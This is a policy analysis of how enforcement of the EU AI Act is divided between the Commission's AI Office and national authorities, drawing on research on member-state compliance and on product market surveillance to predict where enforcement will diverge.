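# Predicting where national enforcement of the EU AI Act will diverge, and what that means for the safety of general-purpose AI

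## Who enforces the AI Act, and where national authorities touch general-purpose models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. It covers companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, and organisations in the EU that use AI in their work.

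The AI Act may be applied differently across the EU because more than one body enforces it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces part of the Act through its AI Office, and authorities in each country enforce the rest. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model and cites researchers' warning that national enforcement still dominates and could make enforcement uneven. Enforcement divergence means that the same conduct, under the same EU rule, is treated differently depending on which authority is responsible. Whether it can affect the large models behind chatbots depends on how enforcement is divided between the Commission and national authorities, a division the EU changed in July 2026.

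### Models, systems and the duties of model providers

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and be built into many different products. Marcelin's examples are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. An AI system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants or software that helps run a power grid. The same model can be used in thousands of systems.

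The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider builds a system on a general-purpose model, usually somebody else's. A deployer uses a system in its own work, such as an employer that screens job applications with software it has bought. A company can hold several of these roles at once. For example, a bank that builds and uses its own tool is both provider and deployer.

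The rules for systems depend on their purpose. The Act bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. It puts heavy requirements on two kinds of "high-risk" systems. The first kind is used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exams, credit scoring and policing. The second kind includes systems that are, or protect the safety of, products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The Act also sets transparency duties for chatbots and deepfake generators, but almost no duties for most other systems.

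Models have a separate chapter, Chapter V. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, has the current wording. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority requests it;
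- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is one "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in that class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic involved). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models on its own initiative.

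Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, which are the part of the Act closest to what AI safety researchers worry about. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, where testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks: AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

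### Only the Commission enforces the model duties

Under Article 88, the Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through technical access that may include source code, and request that a provider reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

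National authorities cannot rule on whether a provider's safety evaluation of its model was good enough, so differing national interpretations of the model duties are not the danger. If the AI Office accepts weak evaluations, it accepts them for the whole EU. National authorities may request the model's documentation, and Article 53(3) requires model providers to cooperate with them as necessary, but neither provision lets them enforce Chapter V.

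Divergence has to come in through the products.

### What the 2026 amendment moved to the AI Office

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers, though not exclusive ones, to monitor and supervise AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision. Parliament passed the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the text.

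The AI Office is now "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The amendment's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) give coherence as the reason. The Commission already supervises the model, so it makes sense for the Commission to supervise what the model's maker builds on top of it as well. The Commission also already polices the largest platforms.

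Four exceptions return own-model systems to national authorities:

- **Regulated products.** This covers any system "related to" products under the safety laws in Annex I, among them toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment, cars and machinery. The phrase is broad. Phones and smart speakers are radio equipment, and the amendment does not settle whether an assistant that a model maker installs on its own phone is "related to" a regulated product. For model makers that also sell devices, this could matter a good deal.
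- **Critical infrastructure.** This covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
- **Banks, police and borders.** This covers systems provided by financial institutions, law enforcement authorities and border authorities, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". But Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, and police and border systems appear in Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception does nothing for police and border authorities. It looks like a faulty cross-reference. Few police forces train general-purpose models, so not much hangs on it yet.
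- **Courts.** This covers systems for the administration of justice. Systems meant to influence elections share the same point of Annex III but fall outside the exception.

None of the four applies to the platform group. They qualify only the rule about own-model systems.

The last sentences of Article 75(1) matter most for divergence. The AI Office has exclusive competence over the providers of these systems, but over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. The corresponding recital says that "other deployers should remain subject to national supervision and enforcement", but gives no separate reason. A plausible reason is that the argument for centralising applies only where the Commission already knows the model and its maker. It has no such relationship with a hospital in Porto or a temp agency in Gdańsk that subscribes to the chatbot. There are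 also many such organisations, and national authorities are closer to them.

The effect is that even the most centralised product has a national side. The AI Office deals with the company that makes the chatbot, and up to 27 countries' authorities deal with the organisations that use it. (EU institutions are a special case: the European Data Protection Supervisor, their privacy watchdog, oversees the systems they use.)

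### One model, five products

Suppose one company develops a general-purpose model that ends up in five products. Under Article 88, the AI Office enforces the duties attached to the model itself in every case, but which authority enforces the rules for the products varies.

| Product | Who supervises its provider | Rule that decides |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own chatbot | AI Office | Article 75(1)(a): same provider for model and system |
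| Another firm's hiring tool | National market surveillance authority | Outside Article 75(1), so the general rule in Article 74 |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system | National financial supervisor | Article 74(6) |
| The maker's own safety system for an electricity grid | National market surveillance authority | Exception in Article 75(1)(a)(ii) |
| An assistant that a designated very large platform builds and runs | AI Office | Article 75(1)(b) |

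**The chatbot** is the simple case until a customer repurposes it, as when an employer starts using it to rank job applicants. National authorities supervise the employer as a deployer. If the new purpose makes the chatbot a high-risk system, Article 25 makes the employer the system's provider in place of the maker. Supervision then passes from the AI Office to a national authority, although the software may be the same.

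**The hiring tool** is the case where national authorities can differ most freely in how they read the Act. Each country has at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market and can order corrections, withdrawals or fines. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company's home authority takes the lead in cross-border cases. By contrast, Marcelin writes, the AI Act has no lead authority for systems, so several national authorities can examine the same hiring tool, each on its own market.

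The Act has a procedure for aligning national authorities after one of them acts. An authority that finds a breach orders the firm to fix it within 15 working days. If the firm doesn't, the authority restricts or withdraws the product on its own market and notifies the Commission and the other countries, which have three months to object. If none objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate measures too. If one does, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. For banned practices, the deadlines are 30 days to object and 60 days for the Commission to decide.

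This procedure can spread a strict decision across the EU, but there is no equivalent procedure for inaction. If an authority never opens a case, it has nothing to notify, so nobody can object and the Commission has nothing to decide.

The financial supervisor oversees the credit-scoring system because the bank uses it "in direct connection" with a financial service. A hiring tool that the same bank builds on the same model has no such connection, so the ordinary market surveillance authority oversees it. Governments may also name a different authority for financial systems if they ensure coordination, so the type of body in charge can vary by country. The exception for financial institutions covers only systems that those institutions provide. If the model's maker sells the scoring product instead, the AI Office would supervise the maker, and a national supervisor would deal with the bank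 that uses the product.

**The grid product** stays under national supervision only if it is a "safety component", meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or that its failure would endanger people or property. A system that cuts power to a failing line is a safety component. A system that forecasts demand to save money probably isn't, unless its failure would be dangerous. If it isn't, the AI Office supervises it, because the maker also built the model. Under the recitals, the provider determines the intended purpose, which gives it some influence over who supervises the product. That influence is limited, because a system whose failure would be dangerous is a safety component whatever its stated purpose. Article 75 contains no procedure for settling a disagreement between the AI Office and a national authority about which of them is competent.

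**The platform's assistant** falls under the AI Office, whoever made the model. The recitals make the platform's risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the first point of entry for examining the assistant, and information gathered under one law may be used under the other only if the company agrees. If the platform embedded an assistant that an outside supplier offered under the supplier's own name, the supplier would be the provider and the platform only a deployer outside the supplier's group. On the literal wording, the AI Office would then supervise the supplier and a national authority would supervise the platform, a split that seems unlikely to have been intended.

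### How a national authority can still reach the model

If an authority finds that the hiring tool marks down older applicants, the fault could lie in the tool's design or in the underlying model. For a high-risk system, the authority can demand documentation and data sets from the firm that sells the tool and, if testing proves insufficient, the source code. But the firm may not know whether the tool or the model is at fault. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that model providers are required to disclose too little for downstream providers to oversee systems that act autonomously. The same lack of information would hamper an inspector.

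Article 75(3), which the amendment left unchanged, is meant for this situation. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because, despite all appropriate efforts, it cannot get information about the model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it "considers to be relevant", so the authority depends on the AI Office's judgement of what it needs. Under Article 88(2), the authority can also request that the Commission use its own powers over the model provider where that is necessary and proportionate, but no deadline applies to that request.

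Article 75(2) is also unchanged. It covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, such as an office assistant that could also rank job applicants. A national authority with sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it, and must inform the other national authorities and the AI Board, where member states coordinate. This works as before for assistants from downstream providers. But the AI Office now has exclusive competence over a model maker's own assistant, and it is unclear how much of the joint evaluation remains in that case.

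National authorities clearly have the power to complain to the AI Office about the maker's own assistant. The European Union's 2026 amendment added a formal procedure for this in Article 75(2a). The authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, and it must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules at stake. It sends the request through its country's single point of contact, the authority that represents the country on the AI Act. When Marcelin wrote in March 2026, the Commission's list had contacts for only eight of the 27 member states. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either announcing that it intends to act or explaining why it won't. If it acts, it must keep the national side informed of major developments.

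The AI Office has four months to decide whether to start, but no deadline for finishing. If it declines, Article 75 does not give the national authority any power to act on its own. The amendment also adds a looser provision, Article 75a(2), which says an authority with "reason to suspect" a breach "may send a request". It sets no required contents for the request and no deadline for a reply. This provision may be meant for informal tips, but it still seems to overlap with the first.

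National authorities also help the AI Office. For the systems that it alone supervises, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. It must tell the national authority beforehand, and if the company resists, that authority must assist, calling in the police where appropriate. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that coercive measures on a country's territory still require that country's involvement. They cite the legal scholar Michiel Luchtman, who observes that the Commission can punish a company for refusing to cooperate but cannot use physical force itself.

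Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask for explanations, but may not question whether the inspection is needed or demand the case file. This step can delay an inspection, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review whether the AI Office's decision was lawful. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, whose officials then follow their own national law.

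These inspection powers come from Article 75 and apply to AI systems. The chapter on enforcing the duties for models contains no power to enter premises, only powers to request information, carry out technical evaluations and request measures. Providers do their safety testing on the model, so to check it the AI Office relies much more on documents and remote access than on site visits with national inspectors.

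### When the rules apply

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine model providers began a year later. The main dates are now these:

- **2 August 2026:** The AI Office can enforce the model duties. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes need labels. Enforcement of the original bans, which had applied since February 2025, also begins, divided between the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor.
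- **2 December 2026:** New bans cover AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Generative systems already on the market before August must carry machine-readable marks in their output from this date.
- **2 August 2027:** Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply with the model duties.
- **2 December 2027:** High-risk rules begin for the uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring.
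- **2 August 2028:** High-risk rules begin for systems tied to regulated products in Annex I.

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 and August 2027 because, according to its recitals, technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late. For now, the national authorities' work on AI systems under the Act is therefore mostly enforcing bans and transparency duties. The hiring tool and the bank's scoring system do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, so nobody can observe how differently 27 countries will apply them.

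The new bans on sexual deepfake systems show how enforcement is divided. A provider violates them if its system is intended to make such images, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The AI Office handles cases involving a model maker's own image generator, while a national authority handles those involving a small company's "nudify" app built on somebody else's model, unless the app is part of a designated platform. A deployer violates the bans only by using a system to make such images, and national authorities also handle those cases if the deployer is outside the provider's group. The AI Office and national authorities will all be deciding what counts as a "reasonable and adequate" safeguard at the same time.

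The high-risk dates also have a grace period that could prolong differences between countries. A high-risk system already on the market when its rules begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Downstream firms often replace the model underlying their product when a newer one comes out. If a firm launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and replaces its model six months later, a national authority will be the first to decide whether that was a significant design change, because the tool falls under national supervision.

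## What research on compliance says about why states apply EU law differently

Political scientists have asked for decades why some EU countries apply EU law less faithfully than others. Much of their evidence concerns directives, but the AI Act is a regulation, so their findings apply to it only in part.

A directive sets a result that every country must reach, and each country then writes it into national law, normally within two years. The AI Act is a regulation, so it skips that step, but each country still has to name authorities, give them powers under national law, set penalties within the Act's limits and find money for staff. Countries can do this at different speeds and to different standards even though they all apply the same text. *Why Noncompliance* (Börzel, 2021) counts failing to apply or enforce a regulation, or keeping national rules that contradict it, as a violation in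 its own right.

Divergence can also start with judgement calls. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a paper with a co-author from the AI Office, points out that experts have no agreed threshold for many properties the Act requires, such as robustness and accuracy. Much of the assessment will therefore rest on expert judgement. Two authorities could disagree about the same test results without either misreading the law.

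### Late law, wrong law and law that nobody applies

Non-compliance covers three different failures. A government can pass the national law late, pass it on time but get the content wrong, or pass a correct law that inspectors and courts then don't apply.

Late adoption of national measures is easy to count and has become rare. According to Commission figures reported by Börzel, the share of directives that states had written into national law rose from 91% in 1990 to 99.4% in 2013. But punctuality is a poor guide to other aspects of compliance. Börzel cites research by Asya Zhelyazkova and colleagues in which earlier national measures tended to be less complete and less correct. Some governments apparently report a measure early to avoid the Commission's scrutiny while they work on the real changes.

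Similar failures can occur under the AI Act. A country can name its authority late, name one without the necessary powers, or name one that has all the necessary powers but never opens a case. The last of these is the hardest to detect from Brussels.

### Unwilling or unable

The oldest dispute in this field is whether states break rules on purpose. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) describes both sides.

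Enforcement theorists assume that a state breaks a rule when it calculates that the benefit outweighs the risk of getting caught, so they recommend monitoring and sanctions. They predict the most violations where a rule requires the most change. The EU's air pollution directives fit this prediction well. Their drafters had modelled them on German practice, and Germany had no trouble complying. Spain would have had to upgrade its whole system at considerable cost, and its authorities refused to implement the directives.

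Management theorists think that states generally want to comply, and that those that fail do so because they lack staff, money or control over their regions, or because the rule is unclear. They therefore recommend help and clearer guidance, and consider threats mostly a waste of effort. For example, after Finland joined the EU in 1995, the semi-autonomous Åland Islands used their own legislative powers in ways that delayed Finland's implementation of directives. The Commission opened 290 proceedings against Finland in 1996, but the number fell to 44 in 1999, once Finland had reached an arrangement with the islands.

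Administrative capacity doesn't fully explain why some states comply better than others. Studies from the 1980s found staffing gaps in Ireland and the UK, which had fairly good compliance records, and few such gaps in France, which had a poor one.

Tallberg argues that the two remedies work best together. The Commission starts with guidance, funding and informal talks, then moves to formal proceedings, the Court of Justice and finally fines. Between 1978 and 2000 it opened 15,577 proceedings against 12 member states. Only 38% reached the second formal stage and 11% went to the Court. The share that went to the Court ranged from 2.8% for Denmark to 20.1% for Italy. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed daily penalties in 21 cases, and the Court had to impose them in only one, over waste dumping in Crete.

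Tallberg interprets these figures as evidence that states back down under pressure. That is probably right for many cases, but the figures would look much the same if the Commission had settled for small concessions or dropped cases it didn't want to fight. They also cover only detected violations.

### Compliance cultures

Gerda Falkner, Oliver Treib and two colleagues studied how the 15 countries that were EU members before 2004 applied six labour law directives, which gave them 90 cases. They also interviewed more than 180 experts. No single factor explained the results, but they found that countries had habits, which they sorted into three "worlds of compliance".

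Falkner and Treib (2007), in *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, then added four newer member states and three directives on working time and equal treatment. They identified a fourth world, and also moved Ireland and Italy into it.

| World | What typically happens | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Compliance usually overrides domestic objections | Denmark, Finland, Sweden |
| Domestic politics | Compliance depends on whether the law suits parties and interest groups; application is generally good | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, UK |
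| Transposition neglect | Little happens until the Commission intervenes | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal |
| Dead letters | Political fights over the law, then weak application | Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia, Ireland, Italy |

The dead-letter cases are the most relevant to the AI Act. The four newer members had written the directives into law better than the older members, partly because the Commission had pressed them before they joined, but much of that law had no effect in the workplace. Employees didn't know their rights or feared for their jobs, and trade unions were mostly too weak to help. A first court ruling could take up to three years in the Czech Republic. Labour inspectors often had technical backgrounds and little expertise in discrimination or working time, and they focused mostly on workplace safety and undeclared work. Some employee representatives accused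 inspectors of sparing companies in economic trouble.

The Czech Republic also lacked the equal treatment body that EU law required. The lower house approved a comprehensive anti-discrimination bill in early 2006, but the Senate rejected it, and the governing coalition couldn't get the absolute majority needed to override the Senate. A regulation could run into the same problem in any country that needs a new statute to set up its national authority.

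*In search of the worlds of compliance* (Toshkov, 2007) tested how well the original three categories predicted the rates at which countries failed to transpose directives between 1998 and 2005. The groups differed in the expected direction, but the differences were only marginally statistically significant. Domestic politics mattered no more in the "domestic politics" countries than elsewhere. In survey data, attitudes to obeying the law didn't separate the groups, although general trust in other people did.

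Toshkov measured how countries write EU law into national law, not how they apply it, so his results don't test the fourth category, the "dead letters". But that category is based on a handful of directives in one policy field. It seems safer to forecast from the causes Falkner and Treib found, such as inspectors without the right expertise, than from the category a country was put in.

### Power, capacity and politicisation

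Börzel has the largest dataset, which covers 13,367 violations across 28 member states between 1978 and 2017. Each is a case where the Commission issued a reasoned opinion, its formal statement that a state has broken EU law. Italy, Greece, Portugal, Belgium and France account for about half of the violations.

Her explanation combines power, capacity and politicisation. Power is a state's ability to resist pressure. Capacity is mainly how efficiently its bureaucracy uses the resources it has. Politicisation is the extent to which a law's costs become a domestic political fight. All three matter both when governments negotiate a law and when they have to carry it out.

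She tested this on the 15 older members for 1979 to 2012. States with more votes in the Council had more violations, and states with better bureaucracies had fewer. National wealth made no significant difference, which helps explain why France and Italy did about as badly as Greece and Portugal, which were much poorer.

Surprisingly, countries with more public opposition to the EU broke its laws less often. Börzel attributes this to their governments' ability to point to hostile voters during negotiations and get laws they can accept. The directive on environmental impact assessments shows how this might work. The British government won a series of amendments in more than 40 working group meetings, although the directive already largely fitted British practice. The German government won no concessions that would have spared it major changes, and it enacted the required legislation 14 years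 after the directive entered into force.

Political conflict after a law's adoption has the opposite effect. Violations were more common where national parliaments had more say over implementation. *Law and Order in the European Union*, an analysis of violations from 1978 to 2002, likewise emphasizes how much autonomy governments have from their parliaments.

The evidence on regions is less consistent. Tallberg describes regions in Belgium, Germany, Italy and Spain that were reluctant to implement laws they had no influence over. Yet in Börzel's regression, countries with stronger regional authorities had fewer violations. She suggests these countries have built routines for coordinating their regions. If so, the number of authorities may matter less than whether they are used to working together.

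She found that compliance was worst, relative to the number of directives adopted, in the environment, justice and home affairs, information society and media, and health and consumer protection. She argues that laws that protect citizens from market failures by harmonising national standards cost more to carry out and provoke more domestic conflict. Much of the AI Act is this kind of law, so it may face similar compliance problems.

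### What infringement figures leave out

Most of these numbers come from infringement proceedings, the Commission's legal procedure against member states. They include only the violations that the Commission noticed and chose to pursue, so they are a weak measure of how authorities apply the law in practice.

A missing national law is much easier to spot than poor enforcement. The Commission opens a case automatically when a government fails to report its measures on time, but it needs somebody to tell it when inspectors are ignoring a law. In Tallberg's data, a large majority of proceedings concerned late or incorrect national measures, and he attributes this partly to how easy these failures are to identify.

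The Commission also depends heavily on complaints from citizens, companies and campaign groups to detect violations. Where people don't know their rights and unions are weak, it will receive few complaints, so the conditions that leave laws unapplied also keep those failures out of the statistics. *Larger and More Law Abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier, 2016) found that new members complied better than old ones in three of the EU's four enlargement rounds, but part of that difference may reflect missing complaints rather than better compliance.

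Börzel accepts that her cases are a small part of an unknown total of violations, but she denies that they over-represent particular countries. In 2007 she surveyed legal experts at the 15 older members' missions to the EU. All but one replied, and more than two-thirds saw no systematic bias. Their lists of the best and worst performers also matched the data. This is some reassurance, although the experts may have formed their impressions from the Commission's published figures. Even an unbiased ranking of countries would be little help in estimating how often inspectors fail to act.

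### Why the Commission takes fewer states to court

Comparisons over time are also difficult because the Commission's own behaviour changed. *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone, 2022) shows that the Commission opened 67% fewer proceedings in 2018 than in 2004, down from 1,952 to 643. Referrals to the Court fell by 87%, from 259 in 2004 to a low of 34 in 2016. Over the same period, the EU grew from 15 members to 28.

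Kelemen and Pavone call this forbearance, meaning a deliberate choice to under-enforce. The Commission enforces EU laws, but it also proposes them and needs governments' support for its proposals. Kelemen and Pavone interviewed 24 people, 17 of them Commission insiders. Several recalled that José Manuel Barroso, who became Commission president in 2004, kept facing angry heads of government over cases he hadn't heard of. His Commission then introduced EU Pilot, a confidential dialogue with governments before any formal case. It was mandatory from 2008 to 2016, over the objections of most of the civil servants involved. When it became optional, the number of formal cases only partly recovered.

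The paper also tests three more flattering explanations and finds evidence against each. Complaints reached record levels, when they should have fallen if states had become more obedient. The Court did not send more of the Commission's cases to its larger chambers, as it should have if the Commission had been concentrating on major cases. The Commission's success rate stayed at about 90%, which suggests that it was not selecting easier cases either.

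Other researchers dispute the explanation more than the fall itself:

- Börzel divides violations by the number of laws and member states. On that measure the rate peaked in 1994 and had fallen by more than four-fifths by 2012. She credits the changing nature of EU law, which increasingly amends existing rules and so costs less to follow. A decline that began ten years before Barroso took office can't all be his doing. But she too counts only cases the Commission pursued, and her explanation sits awkwardly with the record complaints.
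- Hofmann argues that the Commission has encouraged private parties to enforce EU law through national courts instead. Those cases have indeed increased. Kelemen and Pavone answer that both kinds of enforcement had grown together for decades, and that a switch would still need a political explanation.
- Waters (2023), in *The EU Commission*, argues that the EU's repeated crises limited the Commission's ability to enforce, though pressure from the European Parliament and citizens could change its calculation.
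- Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), in *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, say that the figures miss a constant flow of letters, meetings and informal inspections. Condinanzi coordinates Italy's office for resolving infringement cases, so he sees this traffic at first hand. They add that new proceedings rose by 13% in 2020. Their own complaint is about the Commission's wide discretion and the length of cases: in one about waste in Campania, Italy received a fine eight years after proceedings began.

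Forbearance seems to be a substantial part of the explanation, though probably not all of it. The interviews are the best evidence of motive, but they are few, anonymous and based on memories more than a decade old. Scheppele (2023), in *Treaties Without a Guardian*, accepts the finding and calls the Commission's record on the rule of law "spotty at best". Informal pressure may well work, as Condinanzi and colleagues say, but it presumably works better when a government believes a court case could follow.

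### Six predictors to test

Most of this research explains what governments do, while the AI Act also depends on how individual authorities treat companies. Its findings are therefore best used as hypotheses. Six of them can be checked against earlier cases of divided enforcement:

1. Administrative capacity: authorities with enough staff, and the right expertise, open more cases and finish them. This has the best support, provided that capacity means effective administration rather than national wealth.
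2. Economic stake in the regulated firms: a country goes easier on companies that matter to its economy. Tallberg reports governments delaying laws to shield domestic industries, but none of the large datasets tests this firm by firm.
3. Number of authorities involved: more bodies mean slower and less even enforcement, unless they have established ways of coordinating. The evidence so far points both ways.
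4. Domestic political conflict: disputes after a law's adoption delay the national statutes and institutions that it needs. Opposition during the negotiations may have the reverse effect.
5. Clarity of the rule: authorities diverge less over a date or a number than over a standard such as "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.
6. Credibility of Commission action: governments correct failures sooner when they expect the Commission to take them to court. Kelemen and Pavone's findings suggest that this expectation has weakened since 2004. They studied cases against governments, however, and the Commission may behave differently when the AI Office's target is a company.

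## Product safety inspections and the diesel emissions scandal

The EU's lawmakers took most of the AI Act's national enforcement system from the law on toys, machinery and other products. Article 74 of the Act applies the general law on product inspections, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), to AI systems. This law, known as the Market Surveillance Regulation, has applied in full since July 2021, and inspectors have used its procedures on products they understand far better than AI.

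Cars have their own, stricter system, in which a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. That system failed badly in the diesel emissions scandal. The scandal is a useful test of whether authorities are lenient with companies that matter to their country's economy.

### From one inspector's finding to an EU-wide ban

Suppose an authority suspects that the magnets in a construction toy come loose, so that a child could swallow them. The case would go roughly like this:

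1. The authority investigates. It can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, buy samples under a false name and take them apart. Here it sends the toy to a laboratory, which confirms the fault.
2. It orders the company to correct the fault, after giving it at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban sales, withdraw the toy from shops or recall it from customers.
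3. It notifies the Commission and the other countries if the toy is on sale elsewhere. Alerts about serious risks go through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products.
4. Authorities elsewhere must presume that the toy breaks the rules, unless their own investigation has led them to the opposite conclusion. If one of them objects to the measure, or the Commission thinks it contrary to EU law, the "Union safeguard procedure" begins, and the Commission decides, as it does under the AI Act. If it finds the measure unjustified, the first country must lift its ban.

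The objection and the safeguard procedure come from separate laws on products such as toys and machinery, and the Market Surveillance Regulation works alongside those laws. Ashton (2026) explains in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that these laws look so alike because the EU adopted standard provisions in 2008 for use in each of them.

Articles 79 and 81 of the AI Act reproduce the standard procedure with a few changes. The Act sets fixed time limits, which improves on the 2008 text, where the authority sets a reasonable period for correction and the Commission has no deadline for its decision. The Act also protects fundamental rights in addition to health and safety. A laboratory can test whether a toy's magnet withstands the pulling force set by a technical standard, but there is no equivalent figure for how much worse a hiring tool may treat older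 applicants.

A provider can conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though its purpose is on the Annex III list, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Article 80 adds a power for authorities to evaluate the system if they suspect the provider is wrong, and to order the provider to make it comply. Toy sellers sometimes try to avoid toy safety rules by labelling a product "decoration", but an inspector can usually tell that it's a toy by looking at it. Whether software merely sorts job applications or influences who gets the job is much more a matter of judgement, and two countries could easily classify the same tool differently.

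### Uneven inspections and poor statistics

The EU adopted the current Regulation because the earlier rules had fallen short. Those rules were partly meant to make inspections uniform and sufficiently rigorous across the EU. The European Commission's *REFIT Evaluation* (2017), which covered 2010 to 2015, concluded that they had been "only partly effective".

In *The 2026 Annual Single Market and Competitiveness Report* (2026), the Commission calls the performance of market surveillance "still insufficient" and criticises "uneven national control performance". It also reports that the median member state carried out 102 product investigations per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023. At that rate, a country of ten million people would carry out about 1,000 investigations a year, covering products as varied as face cream and forklift trucks.

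A median doesn't show how much the countries differ. Sources also disagree on what this number counts. The Commission's table defines it as investigations that authorities enter in their shared database, ICSMS, while its text describes the same 102 as "parcels". Ashton describes it as the number of products checked per million EU inhabitants, which would be an EU-wide rate rather than a median.

The Commission's online scoreboard, *Market surveillance*, charts investigations by country. But according to the scoreboard, some countries probably under-reported in the early years, which partly explains the strong growth since 2019. A country with fast-rising figures may have hired more inspectors, or its existing inspectors may have started filling in the database.

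Staff and laboratories are harder to compare than inspections. In its April 2026 *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups in EU lawmaking, asked for adequate and predictable resources combined with measurable indicators. This request suggests that good indicators do not yet exist. The Regulation lets the Commission designate shared EU testing facilities, which could help countries that lack their own. Article 84 of the AI Act also copies this provision and requires the Commission to designate at least one testing support structure for AI.

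The most visible numbers come from Safety Gate, where authorities sent 4,671 alerts in 2025, 13% more than in 2024 and 121% more than in 2022, Ashton reports. Ranking countries by their alerts would mean very little, because a country's total is roughly the number of products its inspectors check, times the share they find dangerous, times the share of those findings they report. If two countries' shops sell identical toys, 5% of them dangerous, and one country tests 2,000 toys and sends 100 alerts while the other tests 200 and sends 10, the first will look ten times as dangerous even though its children are probably safer.

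The number of alerts also depends on what inspectors look for. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of alerts in 2025, ahead of toys at 16%, and were the largest category for the third year running. Many of the cosmetics alerts in recent years have concerned BMHCA, a synthetic fragrance that the EU banned from cosmetics in 2022. An inspector can often find it by reading the ingredients on the bottle. Faults that require laboratory tests to detect are bound to be found less often relative to how common they are.

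Selection can also inflate the rate of violations. From April to June 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities targeted toys and small electronics from four major online marketplaces, and 84% of the products tested in laboratories were dangerous. The authorities were looking for products with a particular risk, so this figure can't be applied to all such products. In its scoreboard, the Commission treats a high rate of violations as evidence that authorities are choosing their targets better. That may be right, but the rate would also be high if the products were worse.

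Enforcement statistics for the AI Act will have these problems from the first year. If one country reports forty violations and another reports none, the second may have better AI systems, or its authority may have too few staff to find violations. Better measures for the forecast would be how many systems each authority examined and how it chose them.

AI authorities will also lack the help that product inspectors get from customs, because a hiring tool that employers use through a web browser, for example, never passes a border post. Goods from outside the EU do pass through customs, and the Regulation allows the Commission to set benchmarks for checks there. Online parcels have strained this system, with customs checking 203 of every million imports in 2022 and only 82 in 2024. Low-value parcels more than tripled over the same period, so the number of checks probably rose, but far too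 slowly to keep up.

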